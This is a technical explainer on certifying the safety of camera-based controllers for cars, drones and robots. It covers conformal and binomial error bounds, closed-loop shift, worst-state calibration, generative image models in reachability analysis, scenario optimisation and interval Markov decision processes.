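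A likely reason for the small difference is that the car's throttle is constant, so it enters the corner at about the same time in every run, and the time indicates its position fairly well. State-dependent bounds should help more when runs reach the difficult places at different times.

Coverage was 97.5% with the regional bounds and 94.6% with the time-based bounds, so the regional bounds were wider than a 95% guarantee required. They were too wide because of the union bound over regions, in which a run with large errors in several regions counts against each region's share of ε, even though it is only one failure. Geng and colleagues suggest weighting the regions, as Cleaveland and colleagues weight the time steps, and calibrating one score for the whole run. That score would be the largest weighted regional error and would need no union bound.

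Most of the branching came from the controller, because a small change in the estimate can switch the steering from one side to the other. With a limit of 25 branches, the computation took 49 hours, but merging enlarged the sets to 3.885 m² and brought them within 9 cm of a wall. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved the full 20.95 cm of clearance. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours and did not increase the clearance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branches have formed. A team that only needs to prove that the car misses the wall could have stopped at 25 branches, where the margin was still 9 cm.

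### Why coverage can fall below 95%

In Mountain Car, the time-based bounds with the smallest sets covered 94.2% of the test runs, although the theorem guarantees at least 95%. These figures are compatible because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and the test runs are themselves a sample.

If 200 runs are used to set the weights for time-weighted bounds, 1,800 remain for calibration. True coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points. Testing on 2,000 runs adds a sampling error of 0.49 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to 0.71 points. Even if average coverage were exactly 95%, about 13% of such experiments would therefore give a result of 94.2% or lower. A result of 90%, however, would point to a mistake or to runs that were not exchangeable.

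The same spread appears in the F16 tests of Cleaveland and colleagues, where coverage averaged 95.3%. Its standard deviation over the 100 splits was 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on how many runs were used to choose the weights. Those runs can't also be used to compute C, so using more of them to improve the weights makes coverage less predictable.

Test runs can also provide the confidence statement that conformal prediction lacks. With seven regions in Mountain Car, about 96 of the 2,000 test runs had an error outside the bounds, so the exact binomial bound on the true failure rate is about 5.7%, with 95% confidence. This bound remains valid when the seven-region setting is chosen for its small reachable sets, because their sizes do not depend on the test runs.

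## When the controller changes what the perception component sees

A bound on whole runs is valid only if the calibration runs and the new run come from the same system. But teams often use the bound to adjust the controller, and the adjusted controller takes the car to different states, where the camera records different images and the network makes different errors. The calibration runs then no longer represent the car in use. This closed-loop shift can occur even if the road, the weather and the camera stay the same.

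Suppose the lane-keeping camera's perception error is at most 0.1 m while the car is within 0.5 m of the middle of the lane, but can reach 0.9 m further out, where the next lane's markings fill much of the image. As in the bridge example, a car that starts within 0.5 m of the middle stays there under the usual controller, u = −0.5y, because the errors are so small. However many such runs the team records, it never sees an error above 0.1 m.

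This is far below the tolerance of 0.6 m, so the team switches to gentler steering, u = −0.25y. The offset now follows x' = 0.75x − 0.25v + w, the set |x| ≤ η + 0.8 is invariant, and the tolerance falls to 0.2 m. The proof would keep the car within 0.9 m of the middle if η were still 0.1 m, but steady gusts can push the car from 0.5 m to 0.6 m, where errors of 0.9 m are possible. The next two offsets can then be 0.875 m and 1.08 m, and the second is outside the lane. The control proof is correct, but the error bound it uses was valid only for the old controller.

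Adding a safety margin can cause the same problem as relaxing the controller. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system that is safe in every calibration run and unsafe in every run with the margin. The error in their example is in the dynamics model, not in perception. The model predicts that the state x moves with velocity u, but its true velocity is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. The state starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0.

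The calibration runs use the constant action u = −0.3, which moves the state away from the boundary. Over a run of two time units, a margin of about 1.34 covers the model's error in 90% of runs. But the model has the wrong sign for the action's effect, so when a barrier controller with this margin applies an action between 0.84 and 1.34 to push the state up, it drives the state down across the boundary. The larger action also raises the model's error above 1.34 from the start. Few engineers would use such a model, but the example shows that a larger margin is not automatically safer.

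### Freezing the system before calibration

The simplest remedy is to freeze the network, the controller and all their settings, record the calibration runs, and deploy exactly that system. The safety proof may then use the bound, but the controller may not. The regional bounds of Geng and colleagues meet this condition because they affect only the computed reachable sets, so the car drives the same way however large the bounds are. A barrier controller with a margin of η does not, because every new value of η changes its actions.

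A team can still use a margin if it chooses the value first. It might pick η = 0.3 m, design the controller for that value, and then count the runs in which the error exceeds 0.3 m. If there are none in 299 runs, the failure probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This avoids circularity because the test results don't change the margin.

If the test fails, the team has to change the design and record new runs. Each new design is another chance to accept a bad one, so the team has to divide δ among its attempts, as it would among candidate networks. With ten designs, each needs 528 runs instead of 299.

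Any change after deployment can also alter what the perception component sees. A new network changes the closed loop even if the controller's code stays the same, because different estimates lead to different actions. Old recordings are of limited use because they contain no images from states that only the new system visits. Recalibrating the bound in a simulator takes computing time, but doing so on the road can take hundreds of drives for each software update.

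In return, the team gets a bound that counts only errors the system makes. For the lane-keeping car with gentler steering, new calibration runs could reveal errors of up to 0.9 m near the edge, which would show that the team's proof no longer holds.

### Scoring each environment by its worst state

Dixit and colleagues avoid recalibration by making the bound independent of the controller. Their robot walks through furnished rooms while a pre-trained network, 3DETR, draws boxes around the chairs it detects. The robot plans a path around the boxes. Enlarging the boxes to allow for errors changes the robot's path, and therefore its views of the chairs.

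They therefore score each room by the worst view from anywhere in it. Let A be the space that the chairs in a room really occupy, and let B(s) be the space inside the boxes that the network predicts from state s. The room's score is

R = the smallest q such that A lies inside B(s) + q for every state s,

where B(s) + q means that every face of every predicted box moves outward by q. The previous section scored a run by its largest error in the states that the robot visited. This score uses every state that the robot could visit. A chair counts only in views where it is visible, because the planner treats hidden space as unknown.

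The bound η is a tolerance limit on these scores, and two propositions turn it into a safety guarantee:

- **Perception.** With confidence 1 − δ in the calibration set, the probability is at least 1 − ε that boxes enlarged by η contain all the visible obstacles in a new room, from every state.
- **Safety.** Any safe planner that uses the enlarged boxes avoids collisions in a new room with probability at least 1 − ε.

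The first proposition holds because the boxes contain the obstacles from every state exactly when R ≤ η. In a room where R ≤ η, the space that the robot treats as free contains no obstacle. A safe planner never leaves that space and never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable, so the second proposition follows. This is the joining theorem with rooms in place of runs. Because the score does not involve a planner, the team can try any number of planners on the same calibration data without correcting for how many it tries.

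Covering every state at once also lets the robot combine its views. Enlarged boxes block much of the room at first, but the robot can reduce the blocked area by treating a point as occupied only if every view so far places it inside a box. If the enlarged boxes contain the chairs in every view, so does their overlap. A bound that held for only 85% of views would not allow this, because each additional view would be another chance for the boxes to miss part of a chair, which the robot would then treat as free space.

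#### Results in simulation and on a walking robot

The team calibrated the detector on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. The team used the same 2,000 sampled robot positions in every room, for a total of 800,000 views. For ε = 15%, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 m on each side. A baseline that calibrated on the average over rooms and states, instead of the worst state, enlarged them by only 0.05 m.

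The table shows results from simulated rooms for two planner settings. The higher weight makes the planner emphasize the remaining distance to the goal more.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with an obstacle in "free" space | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average state | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average state | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst state | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state | 10 | 2% | 0% |

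For the baseline, the higher weight led the robot to states less like the calibration states and raised the share of runs with a missed obstacle. Dixit and colleagues associate a larger shift with more collisions, but the higher weight reduced collisions from 14% to 2%. A missed obstacle can lead to a collision only if the robot's path crosses it.

The comparison also overstates the effect of closed-loop shift, because the baseline's bound covers 85% of individual views instead of 85% of runs. A baseline calibrated on the largest error in each run, under the original planner, would have isolated the effect of the shift.

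With the worst-state bound, at most 2% of runs had a missed obstacle, although the target allowed 15%. The bound is conservative because the score counts errors from positions that the robot never reaches. As a result, the robot reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods.

Retraining the detector before calibrating it can reduce the enlargement. When the team used 200 of the 400 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the enlargement fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. With only 100 calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires using the seventh-largest score, instead of the 44th-largest of 400.

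The team then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts, with boxes enlarged by 0.73 m. This reduced a 1.8 m wide passage to about 0.4 m of usable space. The robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With the baseline's enlargement of 0.02 m, it missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Three failures in 30 trials give an exact binomial upper bound of 24% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, so the trials are consistent with the 15% target but too few to confirm it. The real rooms had four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

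#### What the worst-state guarantee leaves out

The obstacles must stay still, because a score over all positions describes a room completely only if nothing in it moves. If people walk through the room, the team would need to score every position at every moment. People may also react to the robot, which would make the scene depend on the planner.

The theorem also requires the robot to know its own state. The real robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the theorem does not cover errors in that estimate. This limitation matters for the lane-keeping car because its network estimates the car's own position. The same kind of score can still be used for the car, but the safety proof must allow for an uncertain state, as the joining theorem does.

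"Every state" in practice means the 2,000 sampled positions. If they were spread evenly over the floor, neighbours would be about 18 cm apart. The robot also takes images between these positions, where a chair leg might disappear from view. The guarantee is exact only for images from the sampled positions. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Dixit and colleagues add no allowance for the distance between sampled positions.

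Dixit and colleagues treat random sensor noise as part of the room, so each position has one fixed noise value. If the noise differed between two visits to the same position, the state would have to include time.

A bound based on the worst state can be too cautious, as the lane-keeping example shows. If the team photographs each road from every offset in the lane, the largest error is 0.9 m. This exceeds the tolerance of every controller considered so far, even though u = −0.5y is safe for a car that starts within 0.5 m of the middle.

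Combining the method with the regional bounds of the previous section solves this problem. The team scores each road twice, once by its largest error within 0.5 m of the middle and once by its largest error further out, and gives each score half of ε. The resulting bounds are 0.1 m for the inner zone and 0.9 m further out. With these bounds, the proof succeeds for u = −0.5y from the inner zone and correctly fails for u = −0.25y. The team can check any other controller against the same two bounds. A later section describes tables of error probabilities for each state, which also do not depend on the controller.

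The images are hard to collect in traffic because a test driver cannot safely place the car at every offset on every road, as a simulator can.

### Enlarging the bound after each update

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) let the controller change but limit how much each change can affect errors in forecasts of other road users. A car plans its route around a pedestrian's predicted path and leaves room for a forecast error of up to η. But pedestrians react to cars, so a new plan changes where the pedestrian walks, and therefore the forecast error.

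The car begins with a bound η₀ large enough to guarantee safety. The team records runs with the resulting plan and computes a statistical bound q₀ on the largest forecast error in a run. If q₀ is well below η₀, the car could probably use a smaller bound and a more direct route. However, q₀ comes from runs in which pedestrians reacted to the old plan.

Two sensitivity constants limit how far the errors can move:

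- **β** is the most that the largest error in a run can change for each unit of change in the car's actions, with the same starting state and the same random noise.
- **L** is the most that the planned actions can change for each unit of change in the bound η.

Their product, κ = βL, is the most that the error can change for each unit of change in the bound. If the car replaces η_j with η_{j+1}, its largest error can therefore grow by at most κ|η_{j+1} − η_j|. The new bound is valid if it covers the measured errors plus this growth:

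η_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|η_{j+1} − η_j|.

The unknown η_{j+1} appears on both sides, because the allowance depends on the bound that it helps to set. Solving for the smallest valid value gives

η_{j+1} = (q_j + κη_j) / (1 + κ) if q_j ≤ η_j,

η_{j+1} = (q_j − κη_j) / (1 − κ) if q_j > η_j.

In a drone simulation, for example, η₀ was 8 m, q₀ was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next bound was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After five updates, the bound was about 1.02 m.

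The formula for raising the bound requires κ < 1. Otherwise, a larger bound could change the plan so much that the errors grow at least as fast as the bound. Lowering the bound does not require this condition, because the old plan always remains available. The proof that the bounds settle requires κ < 1/3, because each update multiplies the distance from the final value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error, and this factor must be below 1. The drones' bounds settled even though κ was 0.6.

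The team can also avoid using L by computing the new plan for each candidate bound, measuring how far its actions differ from the old ones, and multiplying that difference by β. This gives a valid bound without assuming that the plan changes smoothly, but requires many more planning calculations.

The theorem states that each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the latest calibration data. The confidence applies to one update at a time, so a team that wants all its bounds to hold together with confidence 1 − δ has to divide δ among the updates.

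#### Tests with pedestrians and drones

In the pedestrian test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the forecast omitted this reaction by design. Each update used 1,000 runs. The bound settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the target 90% of runs.

When the team recalibrated after each update but left out the allowance for the change of plan, coverage fell almost to zero in the early updates and recovered once the plan stopped changing. The allowance therefore mattered most while the controller was changing quickly. A bound of about 0.54, calibrated once and then kept fixed, also covered almost none of the later runs.

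The drone test is less informative. One drone flew among five others, and no method caused a collision in the test runs. The other drones had learned during training to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the plan changed.

The bound for the five drones also guarantees less than the stated 90%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a 90% bound for each drone and used the largest. Each drone stays within that bound with probability at least 90%, but by the union bound this guarantees only 50% for all five together. Scoring each run by the largest error of any drone would have guaranteed 90% for all five. However, their rule for choosing which error to use as the bound is cautious. With 200 runs it uses the third-largest error, while an exact tolerance limit with the same 95% confidence would use the 13th-largest.

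#### How large the sensitivity constants become

The formula for β accounts for the effect of a small change in the car's actions on every later step. Each step can magnify that effect, so β can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For the pedestrian test, the formula gives a β of about 190, assuming that the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart. If the car changed its speed by 1 m/s, the bound would have to allow the pedestrian's path to move by 190 m. But in the same simulation, the car can push the pedestrian only about 3 m in any direction during the five-second run, so two paths with the same noise can differ by at most about 6 m.

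Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β and L from data instead, by running the system with a range of bounds and taking the steepest change between any two. This makes κ small enough to use. But the estimates can miss a steeper change between the tested bounds, so the guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the system behaves there. The chance that the estimates are too low has to be added to δ.

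#### Barrier and Lyapunov controllers

In the paper with the wrong-sign example, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the update rule to controllers that respond to the state during the run. They bound the difference between the motion a dynamics model predicts and the actual motion. They assume that the controller knows the true state, so their analysis does not involve perception. They use the bound as the margin of a barrier controller or of a Lyapunov controller, which steadily reduces a measure of distance from a target state.

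One theorem shows that q_j plus the allowance is a valid bound for the next controller. Another shows that a controller with this margin keeps the system safe, or brings it towards its target, with probability at least 1 − ε. As before, the computed β grows exponentially with the length of the run.

They tested the barrier version on a simulated vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and a target of 90%. After 20 rounds of calibration, 500 further runs gave these results:

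| Margin | Final size | Runs with all errors within the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the margin with the allowance reached the 90% target. The three margins differ little in size, so most of the errors must lie close together, where a slightly larger margin covers many more runs. All three margins prevented every collision, so the test shows that closed-loop shift can invalidate the bound, but not that it made this vehicle unsafe.

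In a second test, the controller had to balance a pendulum. The three margins differed by only about 0.001, and all three kept the pendulum stable in every run, compared with 36% of runs without a margin. The shift in this test was too small for the allowance to matter.

Neither paper tests a camera. For a perception component, β would have to account for how quickly the perception error changes from one state to the next, like the slope S that Dean and colleagues use. A network's error can jump when a lane marking leaves the image or a reflection appears. In the lane-keeping example, the limit on the error jumps from 0.1 m to 0.9 m at an offset of 0.5 m, so no finite β covers both sides. The update rule could approve a new controller that keeps the car within 0.5 m of the middle, but not the gentler steering that takes it further out.

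## Sampling starting states and checking every image for each

A controller influences every state of a run except the first. Suppose a team samples only starting states and, for each one, calculates the worst case over everything the camera might record from then on. A new controller then changes the calculation but not the distribution of the samples. Ma and colleagues call this approach semi-probabilistic verification.

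Their networks compute the action directly from the image, so there is no separate perception error to bound. The calculation instead needs a mathematical substitute for the camera.

### An image generator in place of the camera

No formula links the state to the image, so one approach, described in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), is to train a model to generate images from states. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network g(x, z), unrelated to the earlier function g(x). Its inputs are the state x and a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that represents everything else affecting the image, such as light and road texture. It is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

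Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns x and z into an action. Its input is a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, which makes verification practical. Katz and colleagues proved that their controller would keep an aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, and they left noisy versions of those images to future work.

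Ma and colleagues verify the combined network with the program α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the program's use in control. The program encloses each nonlinear part of the network between straight lines. For example, a common type of neuron takes an input a and outputs max(0, a). If a lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (a + 1)/2. Combining such bounds layer by layer gives a range that contains the action for every permitted x and z. If the range is too wide, the program can divide the inputs into smaller sets and repeat the calculation on each.

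### The two theorems

Let c(x, ω) be the image that the real camera records in state x and environment ω, and let π be the network that turns an image into an action. The method assumes that every real image lies within a distance γ of some generated image for the same state:

sup over x and ω of inf over z of ‖c(x, ω) − g(x, z)‖ ≤ γ.

The first theorem compares two sequences of reachable sets from a starting state x₀. The real set X_t contains every state that the system can reach after t steps in any environment. The computed set X̂_t starts from the same state, but at each step it allows every image within γ of any generated image:

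X̂_{t+1} = {f(x, π(o)) : x in X̂_t and ‖o − g(x, z)‖ ≤ γ for some z}.

The theorem is that X̂_t contains X_t at every step, and the proof is by induction. Both sets initially contain only x₀. Suppose that X̂_t contains X_t, and take any x in X_t and any environment ω. By assumption, the real image c(x, ω) is within γ of a generated image, so the computation includes the real image, and the resulting next state is in X̂_{t+1}. So if no X̂_t contains an unsafe state, the run from x₀ is safe in every environment.

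For the second theorem, the team draws N independent starting states and counts the number V for which this proof succeeds over T steps. With confidence 1 − δ,

P(a run from a new starting state is safe) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

Each starting state either passes or fails, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a new one passes. By the first theorem, every run from a passing state is safe.

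This treats the sources of uncertainty differently:

| Source of uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Random sample and Hoeffding's inequality |
| Images that the generator can produce | Worst case over every z at every step |
| Differences between real and generated images | Assumed to be at most γ |
| Vehicle dynamics | Assumed to follow f exactly |

Taking the worst case over images prevents good conditions from compensating for bad ones. In the earlier example, the error rate at night was 16% despite a 1% overall guarantee. Here, a starting state passes only if the car is safe both by day and at night, provided the generator can produce images of both. The bound still averages over starting states, so a car that starts near the edge of its lane may face a risk above the bound. The dynamics also contain no disturbance w, so the team would have to add wind or tyre slip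 to the reachable sets.

### Why the bound falls with the length of the run

Suppose some value of z can cause a 0.7 m error in either direction in the lane-keeping network's estimate of the offset, wherever the car is. With disturbances of up to 0.2 m, a car at a distance r from the middle can be up to 0.5r + 0.55 m from it at the next step. The proof succeeds for one step from starting offsets of up to 0.9 m, for two steps from up to 0.7 m, and for three steps from up to 0.3 m. If starting offsets are evenly spread over the lane, 90% of them pass for one step, 70% for two and 30% for three. No starting state passes for four steps.

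The reachable sets allow z to take a new worst-case value at every step, although the light on a real road does not change from noon to dusk between two images. The computed ranges also include actions that no z produces. Both effects can make a safe controller fail the test, and they accumulate over more steps in a longer run.

### What 2,000 starting states can show

With the 2,000 starting states and δ = 0.05 that Ma and colleagues use, Hoeffding's inequality can certify at most 96.96%, compared with 99.85% for the exact binomial bound. If 1,900 of the states pass, Hoeffding's inequality certifies 92.0% and the exact bound 94.1%. Only the lower limit matters, so δ could replace δ/2 in Hoeffding's inequality, which would raise its maximum from 96.96% to 97.26%.

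The published Hoeffding margin has an advantage over the exact bound because, for one controller, it covers every run length T at once with 95% confidence. The exact bound covers only a run length chosen in advance. A starting state that passes for T steps also passes for every shorter run, so the passing share cannot rise as T grows. For a curve of this kind, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin as Hoeffding's for all values of T together.

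### Tests on an aircraft, two cars and a drone

Ma and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

| Setting | Images used to train the generator | Image size (pixels) | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane 11 simulator | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | At most 12.5 m from the centre line |
| Lane following in CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | At most 1.0 m from the middle |
| One-tenth-scale car in a model town | 400, after training on CARLA images | 8 × 16 | At most 1.0 m from the middle |
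| Drone in the AirSim simulator | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | Altitude of 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch of at most 1.2 radians |

All images were greyscale, and the latent vector had ten numbers. An image of 8 × 16 pixels has only 128 grey values.

They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. They started with a controller that already performed well and added a penalty based on the computed limits of the reachable set. For lane following, the penalty is the sum of the magnitudes of the upper and lower limits on the offset, divided by T − 1, so it favours sets that are narrow and near the middle of the lane. They kept a store of difficult starting states and sampled them more often. They also began with short runs and lengthened them as training progressed.

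The resulting controllers had higher safety bounds than controllers trained with three other safe-training methods. Ma and colleagues plot the bounds against run length but do not give percentages in the text. The comparison measures ease of verification as well as safety, because the new controllers were trained with limits from the same kind of program that later checked them. A competing controller could have a lower bound because its reachable sets were harder to compute tightly.

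The new controllers also performed well in ordinary 200-step simulations from 100 random starting states. Their advantage was largest in the drone task, where one competing method failed to train because it had to verify the controller over all possible images.

The drone's task was to avoid an obstacle, but the stated safety requirements concern only its altitude and tilt, so it could meet them and still hit the obstacle. The drone also started from a fixed hovering position, which leaves little variation in starting states to sample.

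### How close the generated images are to real ones

The first theorem requires a limit on the distance for every state and environment. Ma and colleagues checked this assumption with test images not used for training. For each test image, they searched for the latent vector whose generated image matched it with the smallest mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels. They repeated this with latent vectors of 2 to 64 numbers and found that the average error over all test images fell rapidly as the vectors grew longer.

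As with perception errors, the average can be low even when a few images are very poor, so a low average cannot establish the required limit. Even within a single image of 128 pixels, a mean squared error of 0.001 allows one pixel to be wrong by 0.36 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and that pixel could contain most of a lane marking.

The computed sets also have to include γ. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper and the conference text both describe verification over the latent values, but neither gives a value for γ or mentions widening the generated images by it. The conference text refers to an extended version for detailed settings. If the computation left γ out, the published percentages apply to generated images, not to camera images.

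Including γ could lower the percentages considerably. Wang and colleagues found that allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.01 already produced wide bounds on their digit classifier's output.

The generators were also trained on a narrower range of offsets than the safety limits allow. The CARLA generator learned from offsets of up to 0.8 m, compared with a lane limit of 1.0 m, and the aircraft generator learned from offsets of up to 10 m, compared with a limit of 12.5 m. A reachable set can therefore satisfy the safety requirement while including states for which the generator had no training images. Checking the assumption in those states would require real images from them.

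A longer latent vector can bring the generator closer to real images, but it also adds images that no camera would record, which widens the reachable sets. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids this by removing the latent vector, so that each state has one image. Its tests cover a simulated braking system and three toy control problems. On a real road, where the same state can look different from one day to the next, γ would have to cover all that variation.

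*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) also identifies the quality of generated images as a weakness of this kind of verification. It proposes using an invertible encoder to make the result independent of how well the images are reconstructed. The paper covers vision tasks such as recognizing objects in different poses, but does not include a control loop.

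#### Replacing the assumption with a statistical bound

A distribution-free bound could replace the assumption. The team would record complete runs with the finished controller, find the nearest generated image for every real one, and score each run by the largest of these distances. If γ is set to the largest score in 299 independent runs, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of new runs will stay within it. The search for z may miss the nearest image, but this only makes γ larger than necessary. The search must stay within the range of z that the verifier covers.

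Suppose all 2,000 starting states then pass the proof with this γ included. At most 0.15% of new starting states would fail the proof, and at most 1% of runs would contain an image outside the covered set. By the union bound, at most 1.15% of runs are unsafe. This holds with 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. However, closed-loop shift matters again, because a new controller can lead to images that are further from the generated ones.

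The 400 images of the model town could not replace such runs. Even if they had been independent and kept out of training, their largest distance would give an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate per image, which is too weak for a run of 200 images.

### Separate samples for training and certification

Like the earlier bounds, the second theorem requires the team to fix the controller before drawing the 2,000 starting states. Training on those states violates this condition, and a flexible enough network could then pass on all of them but fail on most others.

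The store of difficult states also makes some states more common in training than in use. The share of training states that pass would therefore not estimate the share of real runs that are safe, even if the controller had not adapted to those states. A fresh sample from the real starting distribution solves both problems.

New starting states are easy to get when a computer can draw them at random, although each one adds verification time. If they have to come from recorded traffic, a team may want to use all of them for design. The scenario approach gives a guarantee in that case if the design problem is simple enough.

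### The scenario approach

Suppose a team must choose d numbers, such as limits or controller settings, to minimize an objective. Each sample imposes one requirement, and the team finds the best choice that satisfies all N of them. The failure probability is the chance that a new sample imposes a requirement this choice violates. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states the main conditions: the samples are independent, the problem is convex, and it has a unique solution for every sample. Convexity means any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted.

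The probability that the solution's failure probability exceeds ε is then at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

This is the binomial formula for a fixed design that fails d − 1 times in N trials. Each adjustable number after the first therefore weakens the bound as much as one observed failure would.

A simpler argument shows why such a guarantee is possible. In a convex problem, at most d samples, called the support constraints, determine the solution, and removing all the others leaves it unchanged. If the solution determined by a given group of d samples has a failure probability above ε, it satisfies all the other N − d samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) possible groups, so the chance that any of them produces a solution with a failure probability above ε that still satisfies all the samples is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. For ten adjustable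 numbers, 2,000 samples and δ = 5%, this argument bounds the failure probability at about 3.2%, while the sharper formula gives 0.78%.

The lane-keeping team already solved a scenario problem with one adjustable number when it chose the smallest η that covers the largest error in every run. With 299 runs, the failure probability is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If the network's errors lean to one side, the team could set separate limits for errors to the left and to the right. It would then have two adjustable numbers and need 473 runs for the same guarantee.

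For a small design problem, using every sample for both the design and the bound can give a tighter bound than splitting the data. If there are 2,000 samples and all ten possible support constraints are active, a design fitted to half of the samples has an average failure probability of 10/1,001, or about 1%. A test on the other half would then typically find ten failures and give a bound of about 1.7%. Using all 2,000 samples for both purposes gives a bound of 0.78%. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the two approaches by adding validation tests to the scenario bound.

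Neural-network training is not convex, so it does not meet these conditions. Even if the formula applied, a network with 10,000 weights would need about a million samples for a 1% target. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) extends the idea to non-convex problems by looking for a small set of samples that determines the solution. In ordinary network training, almost every sample changes the weights slightly, so such a set would usually contain nearly all the data and give no useful bound. It therefore remains more practical to certify a network on a fresh sample.

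The scenario bound also assumes that the design does not change the distribution of the samples. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which it does, as in the closed-loop shift of the previous section. Starting states satisfy the assumption if something outside the controller determines them, such as where a driver switches the system on, but not if each run begins where the last one ended.

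## Replacing perception with a table of probability intervals

The probability that a network produces the wrong output for a given scene does not depend on how the car got there. A team can therefore estimate how often the network produces each possible output for each true state, and use the resulting table with any controller. Closed-loop shift changes how often the car visits each state, but not the entries in the table.

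The table also removes the need for a single error tolerance. The joining theorem counts every run with an error beyond the tolerance as unsafe, although most such errors do no harm. With a table, a program can trace the consequences of each error and count only the errors that lead to an accident.

### Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities

A Markov decision process models a system that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

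To model the lane-keeping car this way, the team divides the lane into cells and groups the network's estimates into a few outputs, such as "left", "middle" and "right". The table entry Z(o | s) is the probability of output o when the car is in cell s. The controller and the dynamics then determine where the car goes next. Because each cell covers a range of offsets, the car may be able to reach several cells from it, and the model always assumes the one that is worst for the car.

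An interval Markov decision process has a lower and an upper limit for each probability instead of a single value. A model checker, a program that calculates what such a model can do, then finds the worst case. Let W_t(s) be the highest possible probability of an accident within t steps from cell s. It is 1 if s is already an accident, and W₀(s) is 0 for every other cell. For the cells inside the lane,

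W_{t+1}(s) = max Σ Z(o | s) · max W_t(s').

The first maximum is over all probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. The sum is over the outputs o, and the second maximum is over the cells s' that the car can reach from s after output o. The program finds the first maximum by giving the most dangerous output as much probability as its interval allows, then the next most dangerous, and so on, while leaving the other outputs at least their lower limits.

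### A table with ten states

The exact binomial method gives the lower and upper limits for each entry. If δ is split equally among all the limits, the union bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the table contains its true probability.

Suppose the lane has ten cells, the network has three outputs, and the team records 500 independent images in each cell. The table has 30 entries and so 60 limits. With δ = 5%, each limit may be wrong with probability 0.083%. If the network is right on all 5,000 images, the zero-failure rule bounds the probability of each wrong output at

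1 − 0.00083^(1/500) ≈ 1.4%.

The lower limit for the correct output is 98.6%, so the two wrong outputs together have a probability of at most 1.4%. If any wrong output caused an accident, the bound on the probability of an accident over 100 steps would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. The guarantee would therefore be almost useless even for a network that made no mistakes in 5,000 images.

Accounting for the car's dynamics lowers this figure. Suppose one wrong output can move the car at most halfway to the edge, and the next correct output brings it back. The car can then leave the lane only after two wrong outputs in a row. In the model, the probability of two wrong outputs in any pair of consecutive steps is at most 1.4% squared, or about 0.02%. A run of 100 steps has 99 such pairs, so the bound on the probability of an accident falls from 76% to about 2%. If an accident requires three wrong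 outputs in a row, the bound is about 0.03%.

More data also helps more than before. With 5,000 images per cell, the bound on the probability of a wrong output falls by a factor of ten, and the bound on two wrong outputs in a row falls by a factor of 100, to 0.02%.

### Emergency braking and the width of a cell

All states in a cell share one row of the table, although a network may recognize an obstacle more reliably at the near end of the cell than at the far end. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The object detector outputs only whether it has detected the obstacle. If it has, the car brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its distance and speed. Otherwise the car does not brake. The car must stay more than 5 m from the obstacle.

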